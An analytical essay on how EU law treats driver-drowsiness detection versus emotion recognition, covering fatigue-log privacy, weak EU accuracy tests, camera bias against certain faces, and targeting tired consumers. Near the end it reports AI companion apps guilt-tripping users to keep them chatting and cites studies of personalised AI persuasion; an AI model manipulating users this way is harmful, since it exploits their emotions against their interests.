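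Sleepiness researchers also have two advantages over anger researchers. They can reliably produce the state, because someone kept awake for 29 hours will be sleepy, whereas an insult makes some people furious and others amused. They can also check their estimates against an observable event, such as a car crossing a lane marking. Self-ratings of sleepiness are as subjective as self-ratings of anger, but Åkerstedt showed that the highest sleepiness rating predicts lane crossings.

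It is largely true that software can detect sleep from bodily signs. This is less true of drowsiness, because the clearest signs arrive with sleep itself, and a useful warning has to come earlier, when the signs are more ambiguous. The bodily signs can also be missing altogether, as in Abe's example of older drivers whose eyelids showed no fatigue while their steering got worse. The warning that the EU requires in new cars can rely on steering and lane position without measuring the body.

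The premise fails for pain. According to the IASP's 2020 notes, "Pain cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons," and a person's own report of pain should be respected. By that standard, software that estimates a warehouse worker's pain from a grimace has no firmer basis than software that estimates anger from a scowl. Yet the recital puts pain in the same class as fatigue.

Facial expressions don't follow the recital's distinction either. The 21 expressions with similar meanings across cultures include tiredness and pain as well as anger and fear. These meanings are people's judgements of faces, not measurements of feelings, but they suggest that people read a tired face in much the same way as an angry one. As a result, an observer or a program can mistake expressions of pain or fatigue for emotions, as the Future of Privacy Forum warns. A fatigue monitor could also make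 the opposite mistake and record a sad driver as tired.

### What a record of tiredness reveals

There is good reason to think reading anger intrudes more than reading drowsiness, because anger is usually about something. If a camera detects a driver's anger when the manager announces a new rota, the manager learns the driver's opinion of the rota, which the driver may have chosen to keep quiet. Detecting drowsiness reveals no such opinion. The European Commission lists freedom of thought, alongside privacy and dignity, among the rights that emotion recognition can affect, but a drowsiness alarm does not seem to threaten freedom of thought.

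This argument works best for a single reading. A driver who nods off at four in the morning reveals almost nothing, because most people are sleepy then. But drowsy spells at ten in the morning, week after week, could point to sleep apnoea (the disorder that the Greyhound driver had), a new medicine, depression, early pregnancy, a baby at home or a second job. A manager who knows the driver may be able to work out the cause from a few dates, without software, just as the time of the announcement is enough to explain the anger.

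Some of these facts are more sensitive than a bad mood. A woman in early pregnancy may not want her employer to know yet, and an employer who does know could quietly leave her off the better routes. A driver may prefer not to discuss a second job, even if it is legal. The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions protects neither of them. The European Commission gives "identifying whether a person is sick" as an example of what is not emotion recognition, so it treats illness, one of the most private things about a person, as a physical state.

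Data protection law may do more here, because the GDPR protects health data more strictly than ordinary personal data. Whether a fatigue log counts as health data depends on how far the law considers what someone could infer from it. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held in a Lithuanian case that the stricter protection also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. The case concerned published declarations of interests, in which a partner's name could reveal an official's sexual orientation.

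Under that approach, there is a good case for treating months of drowsiness records linked to a named driver as health data, but not a single alert that the car deletes immediately. The cases in between are harder because almost any record can hint at illness if someone studies it long enough, and a rule that treated every late arrival as medical data would be unworkable. The employer's purpose should probably matter. A firm that searches its logs for drivers with possible sleep disorders is handling health data, even if it calls the project something else.

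The GDPR may therefore rank the two states in the opposite order from the AI Act. Häuselmann and colleagues (2023), in *EU law and emotion data*, point out that the GDPR does not explicitly class data about emotions as special, although they are sensitive. The GDPR could protect a log of a driver's tiredness more strictly than a log of the same driver's anger, while the AI Act bans employers from using AI to infer the anger but not the tiredness. Together, the two laws give little support to the idea that bodily states are less private than emotions.

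### Attention, stress and boredom

The line between physical states and emotions matters most for states that don't clearly belong on either side. Attention is the clearest example, because the European Commission seems to treat it as an emotion in classrooms but as a physical state in cars. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission bans schools from using emotion recognition to infer students' "interest and attention". In its 2026 draft on high-risk systems, it describes an in-car system that detects when a driver "loses focus" and says the system falls outside emotion recognition because pain and fatigue are physical states.

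The Commission has a partial answer. Its draft describes losing focus as drowsiness, falling asleep or a sudden health problem, so the Commission may never have meant ordinary inattention. But the draft doesn't cover a driver who is wide awake and thinking about a quarrel at home, which most people would call a loss of focus. The compulsory distraction warning avoids the problem only because it tracks gaze and infers nothing about the driver's mind.

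Suppose a school points an eyelid camera at a lecture hall. If the software reports that a student is falling asleep, it detects fatigue and the ban doesn't apply, but the school has broken the law if the software reports that the student has stopped paying attention. A student who is falling asleep has also stopped paying attention, so the supplier could stay legal by labelling the measurement as sleepiness. A court could extend the Commission's warning about "attitudes" to this case, but it would first have to decide which label is correct.

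It is reasonable to treat drivers and students differently, because a driver who loses focus may kill someone, while a student only misses part of a lesson. But that reason is about danger and has nothing to do with whether attention belongs to the body or the mind.

Lawyers don't agree on the answer for workplaces either. The Wolters Kluwer commentary treats attentiveness and focus as states of mind that matter for the ban, and suggests that a firm in a dangerous trade might measure them under the safety exception. The firm would then have to meet the exception's conditions, which would not apply if lost focus is a physical state, as the draft guidelines treat it. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Act Update* that the guidelines will not be strictly binding, but expect them to influence regulators.

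Stress has physical signs that wristbands can measure, such as sweating and a raised heart rate, but the AI Act does not say whether it is an emotion. Wolters Kluwer infers that the Commission treats it as one, because the guidelines allow stress monitoring at work only where it meets the conditions of the safety exception. This seems the right result, but the physical signs can't explain it, since they suggest that stress is a physical state. A better explanation is that a stress reading is both ambiguous and revealing. A driver's heart rate also rises in a hot cab or when lifting a heavy parcel, and when the reading does reflect stress, the cause may be the employer or the driver's marriage.

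Boredom is a borderline case between tiredness and emotion. In Russell's sorting task, 17 of the 36 students put "bored" under sleepiness and 14 put it under depression. The European Commission counts it as an emotion and lists it with sadness and happiness in its example of a mood-reading watch. Drivers on an empty motorway are often bored and drowsy at the same time, and monitoring software may be unable to distinguish the two.

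### What the distinction gets right

Lawmakers were right that drowsiness differs from anger in two useful ways. We can check an estimate of drowsiness against independent evidence, and it has a well-established link to a specific physical harm. However, a comparison of several states shows that neither advantage corresponds to the distinction between bodily and mental states.

| State | How the Commission treats it | Outside check on an estimate | Link to physical harm |
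|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | Physical | Hours awake, brain waves, lane crossings | Well established for drivers |
| Pain | Physical | Little beyond the person's own report | Depends on the task |
| Looking away from the road | Not an emotion, if the system infers no feeling | Where the eyes point | Well established |
| Stress | Emotion, in effect | Heart rate and sweat, which exercise also raises | In some dangerous jobs |
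| Boredom | Emotion | Little beyond the person's own report | Possible on monotonous drives |
| Anger | Emotion | Little beyond the person's own report | Possible, as in aggressive driving |

The law permits pain detection, although it hasn't been shown to have either advantage. Physical states also aren't the only ones that can be linked to harm. Anger could plausibly cause crashes, and under the safety exception stress or poor concentration can already count as a danger near machinery. A rule based on the two advantages would depend on what a supplier can check its estimates against and which accident the estimate helps to prevent. Like the current law, it would allow most drowsiness alarms and stop most mood scores. It would also put pain detection under more scrutiny, and nobody would need to decide whether boredom is a kind of tiredness.

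Even that rule would not cover how the estimate is used afterwards. The driver's drowsiness is equally physical whether the car uses the estimate to sound a chime, a manager uses it to cut a shift or an advertiser uses it to time an offer. A check may also be possible without anyone having carried it out. A fleet supplier can call its product fatigue detection, and so stay outside the ban, without showing that the camera recognises tired drivers.

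## How accurate must detection be to protect anyone?

The drowsiness warning built into the delivery van has passed an official EU test, but a camera bought from a fleet supplier may not have. The test is easy, since a system can pass while missing more than half of drowsy episodes, and there is no numerical limit on how often it may warn drivers who are wide awake.

### The test for drowsiness warnings

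The manufacturer runs the test itself, with at least ten people who drive while sleepy, in a simulator or on a road with a safety backup, such as a second driver who can take over. About every five minutes, each driver rates their sleepiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale. The European Commission recommends muting the system's warnings, since a chime might wake the driver and change the next rating. The testers log when the system would have warned the driver and compare those times with the ratings.

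The scoring favours the manufacturer. A warning counts as correct if the rating just before or just after it is 7 or higher, although the system only has to warn at 8. A miss is recorded only if the rating rises to at least 8 without a warning and is still that high about five minutes later. If a driver's ratings go 7, 9, 7 and the system gives no warning, that counts as correct, even though a driver at 9 is fighting sleep. The rule makes some sense, because one odd rating could be a slip.

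The test also depends on sleepy people knowing how sleepy they are. Åkerstedt and colleagues designed the scale to track bodily signs of sleepiness. In their earlier experiment at four in the morning, lapses of attention came with slow rolling eye movements and a surge of alpha waves. In a simulator study of sleep apnoea, *Moderate-to-Severe OSA and Objective Drowsiness Are Associated with Driving-Related Accidents*, however, accidents were associated with measured drowsiness but not with how sleepy the drivers said they felt. If that holds more widely, a system could pass the test by matching the ratings of drivers who underestimate their own danger.

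Testers calculate the system's sensitivity for each driver, and the average is its final score. The system passes if this average is above 40% or if the lower bound of a 90% confidence interval is above 20%. The Commission takes the second criterion to mean that 95% of drivers get a sensitivity of more than 20%. It prefers this criterion because the average can be high even if the system hardly works for some drivers, but manufacturers may use either. For tests on an open road, the thresholds fall to 35% and 17.5%.

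Ten drivers is a very small sample. Each has to contribute only one drowsy episode, so the whole score can rest on ten episodes. In a road test with ten episodes, a system that catches 30% of drowsy episodes in the long run would catch four or more by luck about 35% of the time, and four is enough to pass. A better system that catches half of all episodes would fail the same test about 17% of the time.

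A technical service, an independent body that tests vehicles for the approval authority, then reviews the results and runs a test the manufacturer proposed. One warning is enough to pass, and the service may repeat a failed attempt twice.

False alarms do not affect the score, so a system that chimed every five minutes regardless of the driver would have a sensitivity of 100%. An approval authority would presumably reject it, but would have no limit to cite, because the Commission asks manufacturers to "avoid or minimise" errors in real driving without setting a number. In *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods*, a review for Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, Deans, Guy and colleagues (2025) found the same gap in the distraction rule.

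### A thousand motorway trips

If 50 of 1,000 motorway trips have a dangerously sleepy driver, a car system with a sensitivity of 40% would warn 20 of those drivers and miss 30. If it also wrongly warned on 5% of the other 950 trips, it would give about 48 false warnings, and only 20 of its 68 warnings, or about 29%, would be right.

In general, the share of warnings that are right is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

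where s is the sensitivity, f is the false alarm rate and p is the share of trips with a sleepy driver. All three matter:

| Assumptions | Sleepy drivers warned | Sleepy drivers missed | False warnings | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% sensitivity, 5% false alarms | 20 | 30 | 48 | 29% |
| Same, but 2% false alarms | 20 | 30 | 19 | 51% |
| Same as first row, but 80% sensitivity | 40 | 10 | 48 | 45% |
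| Same as first row, but 200 sleepy drivers (say, at night) | 80 | 120 | 40 | 67% |

Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 2% raises the share of warnings that are correct more than doubling the sensitivity does, but only higher sensitivity detects more sleepy drivers. Warnings from the same device are also much more likely to be correct at night, because more drivers are sleepy then.

In this example, a device that never warned anybody would be right on 950 of the 1,000 trips, or 95% accurate, so a claim of "accuracy" alone is close to useless. A trade headline described Lytx's fatigue detector as 90% accurate. A fleet buyer would need to know whether that means the share of drowsy drivers caught or the share of alerts that were right.

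The accuracy in the first row of the table may well be good enough for a chime. Twenty sleepy drivers get a warning they would not otherwise have had, and 48 alert drivers lose a second or two. The 30 sleepy drivers the system misses are no worse off than in a car without it, unless they took its silence as a sign that they were fit to drive.

Suppose the van's owner stores the same 68 warnings and uses them to discipline drivers. Forty-eight of them went to drivers who were alert, and 30 sleepy drivers have none on record. With a 5% false alarm rate, a driver who is never sleepy has a 64% chance of at least one false warning after 20 trips, and would collect about ten in a year of 200 trips.

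Acting on warnings does more good than harm on average if the share of warnings that are correct exceeds C / (B + C), where B is the good done by acting on a correct warning and C is the harm done by acting on a false one. If a timely chime does 50 times as much good as a needless one does harm, the share has to exceed only 2%. If reprimanding an alert driver does three times as much harm as reprimanding a sleepy one does good, the share has to exceed 75%, which no row in the table reaches. These ratios are guesses, but they would have to be very far off for the chime and the reprimand to require the same share of correct warnings.

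Human review can help by removing false positives, as analysts do when they check video clips for the Australian freight company's system. If they removed nine out of ten of the false positives in the first row, about 80% of the remaining warnings would be correct, which might justify a phone call to the driver. Review would not help the 30 drivers the camera missed, because the analysts only see what the camera flags.

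### What tests of real systems have found

Laboratory results look far better than the EU's pass mark. Deans and colleagues cite a research survey in which camera systems had accuracies from 72% to more than 99%. *A Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System Using MediaPipe and Eye Aspect Ratio* (2025) reports 92% accuracy for a webcam system tested on ten users, with 6% false alarms and about 3% of cases missed. Automotive Testing Technology International reports that the Spanish engineering firm Applus+ Idiada ran 35 tests with sleepy drivers and detected drowsiness in 94% of cases.

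Such figures probably overstate how well the technology works. Deans and colleagues note that many laboratory studies used artificial behaviour, such as people pretending to yawn, and that nobody knows how the results carry over to real roads. According to *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025), models that use heart rate or skin signals may also perform poorly when the cause of drowsiness differs from that in their training data.

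Euro NCAP, which gives new cars their safety stars in Europe, expects much less than the laboratories report. Its *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests a 40% detection rate for drowsiness and no more than 0.5 false alerts per hour of driving, though these figures are not pass criteria. If the 1,000 trips lasted two hours each, a car at that false-alert limit would give about 1,000 false alerts alongside the 20 correct ones, so only about 2% of its warnings would be right. That is borderline even for a chime. For a driver who has fallen asleep, the suggested limit is far lower, at one false alert per 200 hours. A long eye closure is easier to tell from normal blinking than the slow onset of drowsiness is, so it is a better basis for waking someone loudly.

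Independent tests of cars on sale are rare and mostly concern distraction. *Driver monitoring systems 2025* (2025), a test by the magazine What Car?, covered six new models, each taken around a ten-mile loop by a driver who kept looking at the road. Four gave no false distraction alerts, the MG gave two and the Leapmotor three. Two of these five alerts came while the driver was reading a different warning on the instrument panel. The drowsiness functions were also unimpressive. The Kia warned the driver they were too tired to drive after a single yawn, and the MG repeatedly reported that they looked tired after five minutes.

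In *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025) surveyed 3,475 American owners for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Of the drivers who had received a drowsiness alert in the past 30 days, 81% said one had come when they were not drowsy, and 12% said one had come when they were about to fall asleep. These are shares of drivers, not of alerts, so they don't give a false alarm rate. Drivers can also misjudge their own state. Of the owners who complained of needless distraction alerts, 37% had been looking at or adjusting the navigation, radio or climate controls, which the system is meant to catch.

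Even so, 87% of the owners usually drove with the system on, and only 4% had turned it off in their profile settings, mostly because it gave too many alerts or annoyed them. This suggests that drivers tolerate quite a few false alarms if they think the system is useful. The survey probably overstates their tolerance, because only 1.7% of the invited owners completed it and Subaru helped design the questions. What Car?, by contrast, found many systems so annoying that drivers switch them off.

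Protection depends as much on drivers leaving the system on as on its sensitivity. A system that catches 60% of sleepy drivers protects only 30% of them if half of all drivers get annoyed and switch it off. A system that catches 40% protects 36% if nine in ten drivers leave it on. A manufacturer that raises sensitivity by accepting more false alarms can therefore protect fewer people while doing better against the EU's pass mark.

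### Drivers whom the cameras misread

False alarms affect some drivers more than others. In June 2025, a man in Zhejiang, China, borrowed his sister's Xiaomi car, and it kept alerting him to focus on driving, sometimes more than 20 times in a trip, according to Must Share News' *AI mistakenly flags man in China for driving while fatigued*. The alerts stopped when he forced his eyes wide open. His sister did not have the problem in the same car. Xiaomi's customer service called the alerts a normal response and said he could disable the feature, which would leave him with no fatigue warning.

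Carmakers had known for years that driver monitoring systems could mistake small eyes for a sign of sleepiness. Yicai Global's *Driver monitoring systems need to be optimized to detect small eyes* describes complaints about several brands, including one about a car that blew cold air at a driver's face in winter to keep him awake. An engineer told Yicai Global that the systems probably failed to recognise some types of face. In Carscoops' *Some cars driver monitoring systems think Chinese drivers are asleep* (2022), an XPeng owner complained that the car had deducted points from his driving score. Losing points matters little in a private car, but a delivery firm that kept such a score would be penalising drivers for the shape of their eyes.

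Eye shape is only one of the difficulties:

- Disability and scars. Deans and colleagues cite an add-on fatigue camera that, by its maker's own description, does not work for people with one eye, white eyebrows, or rough scars or wrinkles around the eyebrows.
- Eyewear and clothing. Mazda's *Driver Monitoring Camera*, a page of its American owner's manual, warns that monitoring may not work normally if the driver wears glasses, or if a hat, fringe or face mask hides part of the face. Mazda's system came first in the What Car? test.
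- Ethnicity and gender. Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, found significant gaps between groups in software that estimates where people look, and the usual corrections did little to close them.

An average over ten people can easily hide such gaps, as an overall accuracy score did in the ALFIE test of camera models. If a system works badly for one driver in ten, there is a 35% chance that a random sample of ten contains no such driver. If the sample contains one, the system could miss all of that driver's episodes, detect half of the episodes for the other nine and still pass with an average of 45%. The Commission requires the participants to match the vehicle's target population, but the example it gives is having the right driving licence. Deans and colleagues confirm that the EU rules set no explicit requirements for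 skin tone, eyelid opening or eyewear.

Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) awards points only to systems that work for all six skin types on a standard scale, for eyelid openings from 6 to 12 millimetres, for drivers from 16 to 80 and through clear glasses. If the driver wears dark sunglasses, a hat or thick eyelash makeup, the system only has to tell them that it isn't working. That is a reasonable compromise, because drivers who know that the camera can't see them properly won't rely on it. The evidence that a system meets the requirement can be thin, though, because the guidance on road recordings for counting false alerts suggests as few as one person for each band of skin type and eyelid opening.

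Steering-based warnings avoid most of these problems because they do not use images of the driver. They are less accurate on average, and crosswinds and rough roads can cause errors. But they do not mistake a narrow eye for a closed one, so they could be fairer to the van's driver.

### Emotion software on the same measures

EU law sets a 40% pass mark for drowsiness warnings but none for emotion software, and setting one would be hard. Calculating either rate in the motorway example requires knowing who was really sleepy, and nobody has a comparable check on who was really angry. Tests of emotion software therefore often measure only how well the program agrees with the people who labelled the photographs.

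In the review by Barrett and colleagues, people showed the expected facial expression in only 22% of emotional episodes on average, which allows a rough comparison. If drivers became angry in 50 of 1,000 shifts, a camera that relied on the expected scowl and read every face perfectly would notice about 11 of the 50. With the same assumed false alarm rate of 5%, it would also flag about 48 calm drivers, so about 19% of its reports would be right. The 5% is generous to the camera, since people also scowl when they concentrate, as drivers often do. A program that combined the face with the voice or other signals might do better, but its supplier would have the same difficulty proving it.

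Errors in emotion software also differ between groups. *TrustSkin* (2025) describes consistent gaps by age, sex and skin tone in software that analyses feelings from faces, and names driver monitoring as a sensitive use of such software. On present evidence, mood scores do worse than drowsiness detection on every measure that allows a comparison, and drowsiness detection is itself good enough only for mild responses such as a chime.

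### Why better accuracy does not settle the matter

A system that cannot find tired drivers cannot protect them, so a firm that uses one has no safety gain to set against the intrusion. But the law should not allow an inference just because it is accurate. The van's owner should be able to ask a supplier for the sensitivity, the false alarm rate and the results for different groups of drivers. At the moment, the owner would struggle to get a useful answer. Deans and colleagues found no published results from a standardised accuracy test for any system on the market, and they recommend that the British agency help to develop one for the add-on cameras that fleets buy.

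The other half fails, because accuracy is useful to whoever receives the result. Suppose an advertiser wants to reach tired motorists, who may be less careful with their money. With the figures from the motorway example, about five of every 100 motorists picked at random would be tired. Among 100 motorists flagged by the camera, about 29 would be tired at a 5% false alarm rate and about 51 at a 2% rate. The improvement that gives drivers fewer false chimes also nearly doubles the share of tired motorists the advertiser reaches.

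The first camera is accurate enough for the advertiser. It finds tired people about six times as often as chance, and a wasted advertisement costs almost nothing. By the same calculation as for the chime and the reprimand, the advertiser can profit from a share of correct results far too low for discipline. People therefore can't rely on poor accuracy to protect them, because a detector that is too inaccurate to judge them fairly can still be used to make money from them.

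Inferring workers' emotions becomes a bigger problem as the software improves. An employer with reliable mood scores could find out which drivers would accept a worse rota without complaint, and give it to them. This is why the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work needs both of its reasons, the doubtful science and the unequal power between employers and workers.

More accurate emotion software would spare some people harm. A driver wrongly scored as hostile, for example, may lose shifts for a feeling they never had. This is a good reason to want fewer errors wherever the law permits such systems. But the benefit goes to people the software used to misread, while those it now reads correctly lose the protection of being hard to read. Whether a driver is better off depends on what the manager does with the score, and a lower error rate gives the driver no control over that.

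## When does knowing a person's state become a means of manipulation?

An advertiser who wants to reach the van's driver in the last hour of the route needs the same estimate that sets off the chime. The estimate is worth money to the advertiser only if tired people buy things they would turn down when rested. A calculation with invented numbers shows what follows if they do.

Suppose a seller offers an overpriced roadside assistance plan. Each sale earns the seller €50 and leaves the buyer €50 worse off, and each pitch costs €8. Rested people accept 10% of the time and tired people 30%, and one person in five is tired. For a group of 100 people, the results are:

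| Who gets the pitch | Pitches | Sales | Income | Cost of pitches | Seller's result | Buyers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 14 | €700 | €800 | −€100 | €700 |
| Only the tired people | 20 | 6 | €300 | €160 | +€140 | €300 |
| People whom a mediocre camera flags as tired | 12 | 2.8 | €140 | €96 | +€44 | €140 |

A seller who can't tell who is tired earns an average of €7 per pitch and pays €8 to make it, so the plan isn't worth offering and nobody loses anything. If the seller can identify tired people and pitch only to them, each pitch earns €15 and still costs €8, so the inference makes the plan profitable at the tired buyers' expense.

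The camera in the last row detects 40% of tired people, the minimum the EU requires of drowsiness warnings, and has a 5% false alarm rate. If q is the share of flagged people who are really tired, each pitch brings in 5 + 10q euros, which is more than the pitch costs the seller when q is above 30%.

The result depends heavily on what a pitch costs. Rested people bring in €5 per pitch, so if a pitch costs less than that, the seller would pitch to everyone and have no use for the camera. Between €5 and €7, the seller could profit from pitching to everyone but would profit more by targeting tired people, and the inference would spare rested people eight bad purchases. The harm depends entirely on knowing who is tired only if a pitch costs between €7 and €15. Pitches are rarely free, because advertisers compete for a limited number of slots, but if they are very cheap, the main problem is the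 bad plan.

A tired driver who sees a motel advertisement at midnight has more reason to take a room than a rested driver. But the assistance plan sells well at midnight because a tired driver reads the terms less carefully. Both sellers use the same estimate of the driver's tiredness, and a good account of manipulation should distinguish between them.

### Hidden influence and its critics

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's judgement, and coercion takes away acceptable options. Manipulation covertly steers a decision by exploiting weaknesses in how the person thinks or feels, and it doesn't require a lie.

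This fits the seller of the assistance plan quite well. The pitch is visible and every word of it may be true, but the driver does not know why it arrived at midnight. The reason for the timing of the motel's advertisement may be equally hidden, but the advertisement doesn't exploit a weakness, so it isn't manipulative.

The main objection is that some manipulation is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives the examples of nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which the target will almost certainly notice. The seller could add "You are seeing this because you seem tired" to the pitch, and the influence would no longer be hidden. Some drivers would then wait until morning, but others would read the terms no better than before, and the seller would still profit from that.

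The encyclopedia sorts most theories into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. The seller doesn't pressure the driver, because nothing happens to a driver who ignores the offer. Trickery fits only loosely, because on most such theories the manipulator gets the target to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief or misplaced guilt, and the driver's beliefs about the plan may all be true.

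Michael Cholbi's work can be used to extend the trickery theory. People whose resistance has worn down may form intentions that don't reflect their considered values, and a manipulator can take advantage of that. This describes the tired buyer well, but it relies on ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use, and the evidence for that theory has weakened over the past decade. When 23 laboratories tested it together in 2016, they found an effect close to zero. Sleep loss is a different and better-documented condition, so the seller's example could hold even if the theory is wrong, but the 2016 result is a reason not to assume that tired people are easy to sell to.

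Two newer theories better distinguish the motel from the assistance plan. For Moti Gorin, manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. For Massimo Renzo, it exploits people's capacity to decide in order to undermine their efforts to act on the reasons they have. Tiredness gives a driver a reason to want a bed, but not an overpriced plan. According to the encyclopedia, these theories still need to specify which of the many kinds of reasons count. For example, a tired driver who buys a large burger at midnight has a reason to want it then and perhaps a reason to regret it the next morning.

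A practical version of the idea is to ask whether buyers would still be content with the purchase after a night's sleep and learning why the offer came when it did. A regulator could partly check this from the seller's records. If people who bought while flagged as tired cancel much more often than other customers, the seller is probably making money from their tiredness.

Before Calo (2014), legal writing on market manipulation dealt mostly with weaknesses that consumers share, such as a tendency to read €9.99 as much less than €10. Calo, a legal scholar, describes "digital market manipulation," in which firms use what they know about one consumer to find that person's weaknesses, or even to trigger them, and then reach the person at any hour. Finding a weakness differs from triggering one. The seller in the example only finds people who are already tired, while an app that kept its users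 awake and then sold to them would also cause the weakness.

According to Susser and colleagues, Calo treats the practice as a dangerous kind of persuasion, so whether it is a problem depends on how dangerous it is. They consider it wrong because it is covert. Calo also counts loss of autonomy as a harm, alongside economic and privacy harms, so the two views are closer than their definitions suggest. The difference matters most when the financial loss is small. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes the challenge to individual autonomy as a deeper harm than lost money. On that view, the seller wrongs a driver even if the driver loses only €5, but a law that applies only to large losses would not cover the case.

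### Can the inference be wrong before anyone uses it?

Suppose a camera company stores its estimates of which drivers are tired but has not yet sold any. One objection is the risk to drivers. In the example, a tired person who gets the pitch loses €15 on average (30% of €50). If one stored record in ten eventually reaches a seller who makes that pitch, each record costs the driver €1.50 on average, even before anyone uses it. Deleting each estimate immediately would bring that cost close to zero. On this argument, the record is dangerous in the way an unlocked medicine cabinet is, and the company's wrong is keeping it carelessly.

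Martin (2022), in *Manipulation, Privacy, & Choice*, argues that firms merely in a position to manipulate people already threaten those people's autonomy, as well as the efficiency and legitimacy of markets. One reason to accept this is that power over people can affect them even if nobody uses it. A driver who knows that the manager has a mood score for them may smile at the camera all day, even if the manager never looks at the score.

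The objection to condemning the mere power to manipulate is that almost everyone sometimes has it. A car dealer can see a customer yawn, and a wife can see that her husband is too tired to argue. If having the power were enough to make someone guilty, noticing things about people would be wrong. But the dealer's customer can see the dealer and walk out, while the camera company watches thousands of people at once without being seen and keeps a record of each of them. These differences are of degree, but they seem large enough to justify a legal limit on the company that would be absurd for the dealer.

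Still, Martin's argument depends on who holds the estimate. The van's drowsiness warning system also estimates the driver's state, but it isn't used to sell anything and it deletes the estimate immediately. An estimate of tiredness is objectionable even before it is used if whoever holds it would gain from the driver's bad decisions. Estimating anger, however, can be wrong in itself, because it may reveal a private opinion.

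### Has anyone actually done this?

Firms can infer momentary states, and some firms exploit weaknesses in their customers' or workers' decision-making. There is much less evidence of a firm doing both, and most of it concerns Facebook.

In May 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers* says the document ran to 23 pages and covered children as young as 14. Algorithms that analysed their posts and contacts could work out when they felt "worthless", "anxious" or "a failure", and advertisers could reach them when they needed "a confidence boost". Facebook's *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) called the story misleading. It said that Facebook offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state, that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody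 had used the analysis to target advertisements. It admitted that the research had not gone through the company's review process.

That denial has looked weaker since April 2025, when Grassley (2025), the Republican chairman of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee, published internal messages from the time. Joel Kaplan, a Facebook vice-president, asked whether the company was unable to confirm that it did not target people based on their insecurities or feelings. The deputy chief privacy officer replied, "That's correct, unfortunately." In another exchange, an employee wrote about research on young mothers' emotional state.

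Wynn-Williams (2025), a former Facebook policy director, alleges much more in *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*. She told the Senate that emotional targeting was widespread during her years there, and that Facebook identified teenagers in a fragile state and sold access to them. According to Grassley, she also said that advertisers of beauty products and weight loss supplements would target a girl who had just deleted a selfie.

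If that is accurate, it is a real case of the seller's example, with a momentary state as the trigger. The messages alone show only that Facebook's privacy staff could not rule it out, which might be because advertisers could target moods indirectly through other options. Wynn-Williams is a critic who has written a book about the company, and she worked in policy, not advertising sales. The patent application she cites as part of her evidence describes inferring lasting personality traits, such as emotional stability, rather than momentary states. Nobody has published figures on whether sad teenagers bought more. It seems likely that Facebook could do this, but how often it did is unproven. The leaked document describes inference from posts and contacts, without any camera or sensor, so this inference would fall outside the AI Act's definition of emotion recognition.

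The other evidence shows exploitation without an inferred state, or plans without any exploitation:

- Ford applied for a patent, published in 2024, on choosing advertisements for people in a car from data such as its location and speed and what they are saying. These data describe the situation more than the person's condition, though a conversation can easily reveal a mood. Ford's response to the publicity was that patent applications do not necessarily reflect its plans.
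- Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied 1,200 farewells to AI companion apps in 2025. In about four in ten, the app tried to stop the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In the team's experiments, such replies kept people chatting up to 14 times as long, mostly out of curiosity or annoyance. The apps played on emotions, but what set them off was the user's goodbye. They did not need to estimate how the user felt.
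- Uber sent its drivers messages as they tried to log off, such as one pointing out that they were $10 short of earning $330. Susser and colleagues describe this as an attempt to exploit people's preoccupation with goals. The app had no estimate of tiredness, but a driver who is logging off after a long shift is often tired, so the message may well have kept tired people on the road.

Uber's messages show that a firm can reach people at a weak moment without a sensor, by choosing an event or a time of day that usually goes with such moments. A rule about sensors would not cover this, and a ban on inferring tiredness probably wouldn't either.

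Research on personalised AI persuasion is often cited here, but it doesn't test arguments timed to a person's momentary state. In a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 900 people debated either another person or the language model GPT-4. When the model had basic information about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, its odds of moving the opponent towards its side were about 81% higher than a human's. Without that information, it had no clear advantage. A much larger study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, published the same year, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that personalisation added less than about one percentage point. How developers had trained and instructed the model mattered far more. Together, the results suggest that tailoring to stable traits has an effect somewhere between small and large, but they don't show whether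 an advertiser would sell more by choosing a moment when someone is vulnerable.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act forbids AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. The ban would apply to the seller's system only if it met all of these conditions.

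The seller's scheme probably uses a manipulative technique. The European Commission says such techniques typically exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or "situational factors" that make people easier to influence, and tiredness seems a clear example. The Commission also describes as manipulative a system that secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy, which is close to the seller's scheme. The seller infers tiredness rather than an emotion, but this should make no difference, because Article 5(1)(a), unlike the workplace ban, does not depend on the kind of state.

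A system can manipulate people without anyone intending it to. For example, it might learn from sales data that a plan sells best to people whose steering has become erratic, even though no one has labelled them as tired. The European Commission interprets the EU's ban on manipulative AI as covering systems that learn manipulative techniques in training, unless the behaviour is merely incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions.

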